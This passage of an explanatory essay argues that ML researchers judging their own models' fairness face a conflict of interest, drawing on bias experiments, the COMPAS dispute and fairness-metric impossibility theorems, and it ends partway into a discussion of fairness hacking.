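# External accountability for ethical standards in machine learning research

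## Why judging one's own research is a conflict of interest

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers make decisions about people using machine learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Usually the researchers who built a model also judge whether it treats people fairly and what harm it could do. This is self-evaluation, in which researchers or developers judge the ethics of their own work by standards they choose. Under external accountability, they must answer to someone outside the project who can question the work and impose a consequence.

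Suppose a research team builds a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. The team wants to show that the model is fair to two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, used to compare how a system treats people). From the many available fairness metrics, which are numbers that summarise how differently a system treats groups, the team picks one, runs the test on its own data and reports that the model passes. The report is truthful, and a reader who repeated the calculation would get the same number. But the team wanted a publishable paper, and it chose the test, ran it and alone decided what would happen if the model failed.

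### What the choice of metric decides

The invented counts below show how much depends on that choice. A "positive" prediction is that the applicant will repay, in which case the bank approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 60 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 15 |
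| All approved | 65 | 45 |

The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves. It is 60 out of 80 in group A and 30 out of 40 in group B, or 75% in both. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves. It is 5 out of 20 in group A and 15 out of 60 in group B, or 25% in both. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so this model satisfies it exactly.

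Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The model fails this test, approving 65% of group A and 45% of group B. It also fails predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people with a positive prediction turn out positive in each group. In group A, 60 of the 65 approved applicants repay (92%), compared with 30 of 45 (67%) in group B.

So the team can truthfully report a fair model or an unfair one. It cannot escape the choice by building a better model, because when groups repay at different rates no model that approves anyone can satisfy all three conditions. People with different stakes would also choose differently. A creditworthy applicant in group B may care most about the true positive rate, a community with little access to credit about the approval rate, and a lender about how many approved borrowers default. (The table also supposes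 that somebody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender never finds out, and has to estimate it, which is one more choice for the team.)

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, objected that any engineer with a data set could build a notion of fairness into a system without consulting anyone who might disagree. They proposed that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness in context and give the people affected a way to agree or object. They also pointed out that a metric addresses only part of the problem, since one can ask whether the results are fair, whether the method is fair, and whether anybody should build the system at all. Their example was models that predict mental health from social media posts. Such models had passed peer review, yet users objected strongly when Facebook classified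 teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless", and equal error rates across groups would not have answered that objection.

### A property of the situation

The loan team has a conflict of interest in the sense used in medicine, where the term has been debated for decades. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For the loan team, the primary interest is a correct account of how the model treats people. The secondary interests include publication, the next grant and the good opinion of colleagues. *Principles* describes most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, within limits. The conflict exists whether or not the team gives way to these interests,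 so pointing it out is not an accusation, though it is easily heard as one.

The same committee considered two replies that professionals often make. The first is that a person of good reputation would never let such an interest sway a decision. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that a serious attempt would be intrusive, and that a rule about circumstances makes the attempt unnecessary. The second reply is that the decision should be judged by its results. But many of the people affected cannot assess the results, and those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Many research decisions are also close calls, with reasonable arguments for several options. The choice among the three metrics above is one of these, so a biased choice would be hard to detect by inspecting it afterwards.

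Judging research involves choosing a standard, measuring the work against it, and imposing a consequence when the work falls short. In the loan example, the team has the power to do all three. It selects equalized odds, computes the rates, and decides whether a bad result means a redesign, a line in the limitations section, or nothing.

External accountability takes at least some of this judgment away from the research team. It requires a forum, meaning a person or body outside the project to whom the researchers owe an explanation, and who can ask further questions and sanction them if the answers are poor. A regulator that can fine a lender and a committee that can withhold permission for a study are both such forums. A critic on social media can ask good questions but cannot impose sanctions. An in-house ethics group may be able to stop a project, but it belongs to the organisation that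 wants the project to succeed.

### How interest bends an honest judgement

The conflict would matter less if honest people could set their interests aside. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they can. Some of the oldest experiments resemble the loan team's situation because they concern choosing between principles of fairness.

Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, describes an experiment by van Avermaet in which participants filled in questionnaires until the experimenter stopped them. They then received money to divide between themselves and another participant, who had supposedly already left. Some were told that the other person had worked half as long and finished half as many questionnaires, some that the other person had done twice as much on both measures, and some that the other person was ahead on one measure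 and behind on the other. Participants could have kept all the money, but almost all of them sent a share. Those who had done twice as much on both measures kept twice as much money as they sent, which is division by merit. Those ahead on only one measure kept more than half, whichever measure it was. Those behind on both kept about half, which is equal division rather than division by merit. Each of these divisions follows a respectable principle, but participants on average chose the principle that paid them best.

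A stake in the result can also affect measurement, even when the standard is fixed. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their colleges and counted the infractions. For each team, students from the opposing college counted more infractions than the team's own students did.

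Such studies leave open whether people believe what they report or are only making the best case for themselves. In the early 1990s, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues designed a bargaining experiment in which self-deception could cost participants money. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version of it. Two participants play the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The plaintiff wants $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from an actual Texas case, and both know that the other has read them. Each then writes down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement, and guesses what a real judge awarded based on the same materials. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a small bonus.

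The plaintiff and defendant then bargain for up to 30 minutes over real money, at a dollar for every $10,000 in the case. Each five-minute round without agreement costs each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. A participant therefore gains nothing from an optimistic guess about the award and loses money by acting on one. Even so, Babcock and colleagues report that in this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs with widely differing guesses were also much more likely to end in a costly dispute.

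Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer then varied when participants learned their side, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some learned it before they read the case. Others read the case, judged what was fair and predicted the award, and learned their side only just before the bargaining began. The second group's predictions were more like a neutral party's, according to Dana, and the group settled markedly more often. Both groups faced the same bargaining task and differed only in whether they had a stake while they weighed the evidence, so stubbornness or poor tactics cannot explain the difference. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

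This suggests that timing matters in research. A team that commits to a metric before it knows which ones its model passes is closer to the participants who read first. Preregistration, the public recording of hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, rests on a similar idea.

It seems safest to treat the bias as real and its effect on settlement as possibly modest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when participants knew their side before reading, but the difference was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because the direction matched and the slanted weighing of legal arguments fully accounted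 for the drop in settlements.

Evidence on the bias itself, apart from its effect on bargaining, is stronger. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports on a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading American law schools argued a mock Supreme Court case as counsel for one side or sat as justices. Their roles had nothing to do with their own views. In an anonymous survey afterwards, more than half of the petitioner's counsel predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the respondent's counsel. The justices fell in between. The true odds are unknown, but the two sides' predictions could not both have been accurate. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

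### Why good intentions do not cure it

Spamann also tried a remedy. Half of the students in two semesters first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect. The earlier bargaining researchers had tried explaining the bias to participants. Dana reports that this helped people recognise bias, but mostly in their opponents, and that those who admitted to some bias of their own badly underestimated it.

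Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. They think people check themselves for bias by looking inward, find no memory of having been biased, and conclude that they were not, but judge others by their behaviour. In a survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16% believed the same of other physicians. In another study, drug companies sponsored 20 physicians to attend seminars. All but one denied beforehand that the seminar would influence them, but their hospital's use of the drugs rose afterwards, even relative to the national trend. On this evidence, even a researcher's sincere statement that funding played no part in the choice of a metric is weak evidence that it didn't.

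Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did work. Babcock and colleagues ran the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs of business students and had half of the students make such a list before bargaining. Without the list, the average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions was $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. The samples are small and the estimates are rough, but the contrast with the failed reminders makes sense. People who are asked only to be neutral can keep searching the evidence as before, whereas listing weaknesses requires them to look at evidence they had neglected.

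There are fair objections to applying these experiments to machine learning. The participants were mostly students, the stakes were low, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Dana answers the objection about students with a study of professional auditors, who showed much the same bias. This helps, but choosing a fairness metric over several months, with colleagues looking on, is a different task from guessing a judge's award. The experiments establish that a conflict of interest can distort an honest person's judgement, but not how often this happens in machine learning laboratories.

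### What disclosure adds

The standard response to a conflict of interest is to declare it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from such conflicts includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and leaves everyone free to carry on, but it can make advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest made advice more biased. Advisers examined a jar of coins up close, then advised other participants on how much money it held. Those participants earned money for accurate guesses, but the advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When advisers had to disclose this arrangement, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did significantly worse because they didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.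 Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more to counter the discount they expected, and also felt morally licensed to do so because they had given fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Later laboratory studies disagree about whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure helped, and argue that these often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. It is harder to discount advice from someone who is honest but biased. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) recounts similarly mixed evidence from disclosure laws for doctors. After Massachusetts required disclosure, prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions of several classes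 of drug. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments from drug companies to prescribers, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

Even a candid disclosure would not tell readers of the loan paper how much to doubt its results. Suppose the paper states that a bank funded the work and that the team itself chose equalized odds as the fairness metric. Readers would then have a reason for doubt, but the model may still be good. To find out, someone would need the data to compute the other metrics.

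### Industry money and other motives

Machine learning was slow to adopt even the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR) from 2015 to 2019. The share of papers with both university and company affiliations grew by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share with only university affiliations fell by 2.9 points a year and the share from companies alone stayed flat. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers thanked a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict of interest statement.

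These figures are approximate because they come from automatic searches for names and phrases. They probably understate the ties, since a professor who also held a company post but listed only the university would count as purely academic. But an acknowledgement thanking a company is not evidence that the company distorted the research. Hagendorff and Meding also found that industry papers considered social impact at least as much as academic papers did, so corporate money may not explain the whole problem.

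In a newer study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues closely read and annotated a smaller sample, 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Authors with company affiliations appeared on 24% of the papers from 2008 and 2009 and 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. When funding is included, 79% of the later papers had some tie to a corporation. Highly cited papers are not typical, and the figures are dated because both studies stop at 2019. Still, the figures show that company ties had become common in the field's leading work well before the present generation of AI systems.

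Conflict of interest rules focus mostly on money because, as the National Academies committee explained, it is easier to count and regulate than other interests, though not necessarily more corrupting. A researcher without company funding still has an interest in publishing and in protecting their reputation, and a list of funders would show neither. Birhane and colleagues describe acceptance at the main conferences as a valuable commodity in the evaluation of researchers, and a paper whose model fails its own fairness test is presumably harder to get accepted. The interest in reputation lasts longer, because a researcher known for a method has a reason to keep finding it harmless.

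Researchers can also miss harms because of gaps in their education, which differs from a conflict of interest because nobody gains by it. Of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 96 appealed to performance as a value and none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. One paper discussed possible negative effects and another touched on them. Most of these researchers had probably never learned to look for such effects. An independent reviewer with the same education may well miss the same harm. Catching it takes someone with different knowledge, such as a lawyer, a social scientist or, for a lending model, a person who has applied for a loan.

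### The case for self-evaluation

Self-evaluation has advantages that partly explain why it is the usual arrangement. The people who built a model know where its data came from, which shortcuts they took and where it tends to fail. An outsider may need weeks to learn this, or may never get access to the data and code. A team that notices a skewed sample in the first month can also fix it easily, while a reviewer who finds it in the finished paper can only point it out. Outside review costs money, takes time and can delay work that would help people. Reviewers also make mistakes, and when a cautious committee blocks a useful medical model, no one records the resulting harm.

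Some questions belong to specialists. Skirpan and Gorelick doubt engineers' authority, but they suggest that experts may be best placed to judge whether a sample is sound or whether the available features closely approximate what the model should predict. They also distinguish objectives on which nearly everyone agrees, such as finding tumours in a scan, from disputed ones, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Self-chosen standards are less worrying when people agree on the goal. The business students listed the weaknesses in their own case without an outside supervisor, which suggests that a well-designed internal procedure can remove a good deal of bias.

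The experimenters, however, had to require the list. They chose the wording of the task, and the students had no say. Students who weren't given the task showed no sign of having thought of it themselves. A research team that adopted the same practice voluntarily could drop it the week before a deadline. Insiders' knowledge of the system also justifies giving them some of the three powers more than others. It is a strong reason to let the team take part in the measurement, but a much weaker reason to let the team alone decide whether applicants are owed equal approval rates or equal error rates. That depends on what a lender owes to the public, which the team knows no more about than anyone else. It is hardly a reason to let the team decide the consequence of failure, since the team would bear it.

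## The COMPAS dispute: two fairness measures, two verdicts

In 2016 a team of journalists and a software company reached opposite conclusions from the same table of real counts about whether a model was fair. The model, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, developed it, and American judges and parole boards use its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and release. COMPAS converts a defendant's questionnaire answers and criminal record into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

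Outsiders had rarely checked such tools. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of them and found that, for most, only one or two American studies had examined validity, and that the developers had often done those studies themselves. US attorney general Eric Holder later asked the US Sentencing Commission to study possible bias. The commission did not launch a study, so ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, did its own.

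### What each side measured

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept the 11,757 people scored at that stage and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a period they took from Northpointe's guide. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". After dropping people without two years of records, they arrived at these counts.

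| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total (N) | 3,696 | 2,454 |

A positive prediction here is bad for the person, the opposite of the loan example. TP and FP stand for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives.

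ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 349 out of 1,488, or 23%. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low-risk label, compared with 28% of Black defendants. The journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

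Northpointe grouped people by the label they had received. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This share is called the positive predictive value, and predictive parity means that it is roughly equal across groups. The company said it had designed COMPAS to achieve this. According to ProPublica, it also dismissed the errors counted by the journalists, saying they were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the finding of bias outright.

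The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool by a related test, calibration, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They argued that calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, is the accepted check. In the Broward data, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% at medium scores and 73% and 75% at high scores. The researchers stated that they were not advocating for COMPAS. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which had developed its own risk tool, so this defence was independent of Northpointe but not of the wider practice of risk assessment.

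Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by merging medium with high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That may well be right, but the criticism applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scale before trial.

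### Why the two measures conflict

The gap in error rates was not peculiar to Broward County. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it follows from an identity linking four quantities, each of which comes from the counts in the table:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends: (TP + FN) / N.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend: TP / (TP + FP).
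- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk: FN / (TP + FN).
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk: FP / (FP + TN).

The group contains pN reoffenders, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

Among people labelled higher risk, false positives stand to true positives as 1 − PPV stands to PPV, so

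FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The group contains (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Dividing FP by this number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With unrounded values, the product of the three factors is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, or about 45%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. These are the rates ProPublica published.

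If Northpointe had made the PPV and the false negative rate equal across the groups, only the first factor would differ. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then be 1.059/0.649, or about 1.6, times the rate for white defendants. Removing that gap would mean giving up equality in either the PPV or the false negative rate. Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV and false positive rate for Black defendants matched the figures for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to around 70%, meaning the tool would miss that share of those who went on to reoffend.

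A tool can satisfy both fairness measures if it never wrongly labels anyone higher risk. Then 1 − PPV is zero, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can also be equal. Such a tool could still miss some reoffenders, so a yes-or-no label can meet both measures without predicting perfectly. A tool that identifies no reoffenders also meets both, but it would be useless. No real risk tool comes close to either exception.

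Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
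- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Then p = px + (1 − p)y. If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups, so the equation must hold for both groups' values of p. If those values differ, x must be 1 and y must be 0, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

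Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a judge's unaided estimate.

### What the theorems settle

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute reported accurate figures from the same table. COMPAS appears biased when judged by error rates but not when judged by predictive parity. So whoever chooses the metric can determine the verdict, provided the base rates differ and both sides know roughly how the tool behaves.

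Choosing between the two fairness measures takes more than mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses COMPAS to teach mathematics students that researchers may be unable to solve fairness problems with technical tools alone.

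A longer list of metrics would not remove the need to choose. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) considered criteria that compare some average between two groups. They proved that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite list will fail some further test, even when the base rates are equal. The further test may not be one that anybody cares about, but passing a checklist still cannot certify a model as fair, and someone has to say which tests matter. Matsui Smola and Smola also point out that in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they could not all be satisfied at once.

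The theorems are not evidence that either side cheated. Northpointe's measure was familiar in its field. ProPublica took its simple table from a 2006 study of a different risk tool, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that the tool had wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white people. Precedent does not rule out bias, since van Avermaet's participants could also appeal to respectable principles. Hamilton (2019), who studied how the two sides argued, lists the choice of classification error as one of their strategies. But choosing a measure that favours one's case is different from trying many until one gives the wanted answer, and there is no sign that either side did the latter.

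### Reasons for choosing one metric

That leaves room for a considered choice between the two measures, and each side had arguments for its own. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that without calibration, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. This would happen if, for example, a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 45% risk for the other. The judge also sees only the score, and so cannot sort defendants by what they will go on to do, as ProPublica did afterwards.

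Defenders of predictive parity add that unequal error rates can arise without unequal treatment. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, everyone has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and the tool estimates each chance correctly. It labels those with a 60% chance higher risk. The first group has 50 such people, of whom 20 do not reoffend, and the second has 20, of whom 8 do not. The PPV is 60% in both groups. But the first group has 60 non-reoffenders in total and the second has 72, so the false positive rates are 33% and 11%. Northpointe was referring to this effect when it called the disparity a natural consequence of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores.

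Equalising the error rates in this example would require a different cut-off for each group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the objection that two people with the same score could then get different labels. Some critics also argue that moving the cut-offs reduces public safety, because courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes.

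The argument for equal error rates focuses on the people a tool wrongly labels. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro had co-written a paper proposing equal error rates as a definition of non-discrimination. He said in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. In the example above, the tool's scores are equally well calibrated for both groups, yet a harmless member of the first group is three times as likely as one of the second to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

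Chouldechova calculated how the gap in false positive rates could lead to unequal penalties. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend, compared with white defendants who do not, is that penalty multiplied by the gap. If the label added 12 months in custody, the Broward figures would mean an average of about two and a half extra months for these Black defendants. Part of the gap remained after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones.

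For penalties of this kind, Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups. When the Broward scores were reworked to be wrong equally often about both groups, the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A higher-risk label would then have meant different things for the two groups, which is what defenders of calibration object to.

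The choice between the measures depends largely on how the label is used. If courts use it to send people to prison, false positives do the most harm, and there is a strong case for equal error rates. If an agency uses it to allocate places on a support programme, a false positive may benefit the person, and the agency mainly needs to know that a given score indicates the same risk for everyone. Broward County used the scores to help decide whom to detain before trial, which seems to favour ProPublica's measure, though someone who gives more weight to treating identical scores identically could reasonably disagree.

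### The data both sides shared

The table contained an error that neither side noticed. The journalists meant to include only people they could follow for two years. They correctly left out people scored after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this mistake added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. So ProPublica's main finding still holds, and the scores look slightly further from predictive parity.

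Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores et al. had both reanalysed the data without catching the mistake. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had published its files. Others used the same files to study groups that the original dispute had left out. For example, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compares outcomes for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants. The disparities researchers find depend on the groups they compare as well as the metric they use.

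A more basic problem is that courts want to know about crimes, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, some people counted as non-reoffenders did reoffend, and every rate in the dispute changes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, base their reply to ProPublica's critics on this point. They found that models such as COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the data. They also argue that adjusting for fairness need not make predictions of actual crime less accurate, since accuracy measured against biased arrest records is a poor guide to how well a model predicts crime.

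Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If the true rates of offending are equal, the theorems no longer apply, and a tool that predicted crime itself could in principle meet all the conditions. But, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, so nobody can show that the rates are equal either. The choice of which outcome to predict therefore comes before the choice of fairness metric, and Northpointe had made both choices before any outsider examined the tool.

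### Who had standing to choose

Northpointe knew best what the score could predict and which trade-offs were available, but it also sold the product and defended COMPAS by the standard it had designed COMPAS to meet. ProPublica had no stake in sales, though it had an interest in a striking story. It contributed an independent measurement and a rival standard but could not impose consequences on Northpointe. In December 2016, ProPublica reported that Northpointe had no comment on the new research.

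The courts had more power to change the tool but did not use it. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, a defendant's challenge to COMPAS. The Washington Post (2016) reported that the court cited the controversy in its ruling and upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2017, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*. A judge deciding one person's appeal is also poorly placed to decide how errors should be distributed among thousands of defendants.

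A legislature is better placed to decide which figures an audit of a risk tool must report. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia already allowed such tools in sentencing when Chouldechova wrote, and a legislature that permits a tool can also specify the figures its audits must include. New York City later did this for hiring software, but did not set a pass mark. Legislators must defend such a choice in public, though some of the people most affected cannot vote.

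Defendants had the least say in the choice of fairness metric. Their main route was to challenge a score in court, one case at a time, with a lawyer's help. In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender told defence lawyers, in *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, that the new research supported a racial bias challenge to COMPAS. Researchers have since tried to bring more points of view into the choice of metric. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that the choice should take account of stakeholders' interests, public perceptions of fairness and the law, and suggests that COMPAS's designers and ProPublica's journalists may simply have had different perspectives. A COMPAS case study in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) matches each stakeholder to the metric that best fits their values,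 but the researchers do the matching themselves rather than asking defendants.

It seems most defensible for statisticians, including the developer's, to establish the drawbacks of each metric, and for a public body to choose among the metrics after hearing from the people scored. The choice determines who will bear the mistakes of a public power. Broward County officials could have changed the cut-off or stopped using the scores without waiting for a court or a legislature, but they had made no changes by December 2016.

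## Experiments in making the same model look fair or unfair

Neither side in the COMPAS dispute seems to have tried one measure after another until it found a helpful one. Researchers have since run experiments to test how much someone could gain by doing that. They call it fairness hacking, which means trying different metrics, groups, data or models until they give the desired fairness result.

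The name comes from p-hacking, an older problem in statistics. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a test on noise has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a significant result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on noise has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such result, and can publish it without mentioning the rest. The published calculation is correct, but readers cannot judge the result without knowing about the other 19 tests.

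In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) point out two differences between p-hacking and fairness hacking. A p-hacker wants a significant result, but a fairness hacker may want to find a significant gap between groups or to find none, depending on whether they are a company's critic or the company itself. Fairness also has many competing definitions, so a fairness hacker can change what the test measures as well as the data it uses.

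### Searching across groups and across metrics

Meding and Hagendorff tried two kinds of search for ways to make the same model look fair or unfair. In the first, they kept one metric and varied the attribute used to divide people into groups. They simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and a model that was right 75% of the time whatever the attribute. The model had no bias, yet by chance it was noticeably less accurate for people with some of the attributes. At the 0.05 level, about 50 of the 1,000 gaps in accuracy between people with and without an attribute should look significant. Someone could allege bias by picking one of those attributes, or deny it by picking one with a gap near zero.

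They then used real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers Americans' use of medical care. They trained a simple model to predict how much care patients would use, and compared its results across 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. With that many tests, some gaps will look significant by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests:

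0.05 / 134 = 0.00037.

A stricter threshold means a wider confidence interval, the range of gaps that are compatible with the data. At 0.05 the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and at 0.00037 it extends about 3.56, so every interval becomes about 1.8 times as wide. If an interval includes zero, the gap is not significant. These are the results for race, in percentage points:

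| Metric | Gap | Interval at 0.05 | Interval at 0.05/134 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity (demographic parity) | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before correction, but only the statistical parity gap is significant afterwards. *Fairness Hacking* states in its text that the error rate gap also stays significant, but its table correctly shows that it does not. The uncorrected interval for the error rate gap extends 3.7 points either side of −6.4. The correction makes the interval 1.8 times as wide, so it extends about 6.7 points either side and includes zero.

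The paper also misprints the formula for the interval. The variances of the two groups' rates should be added:

gap ± z × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

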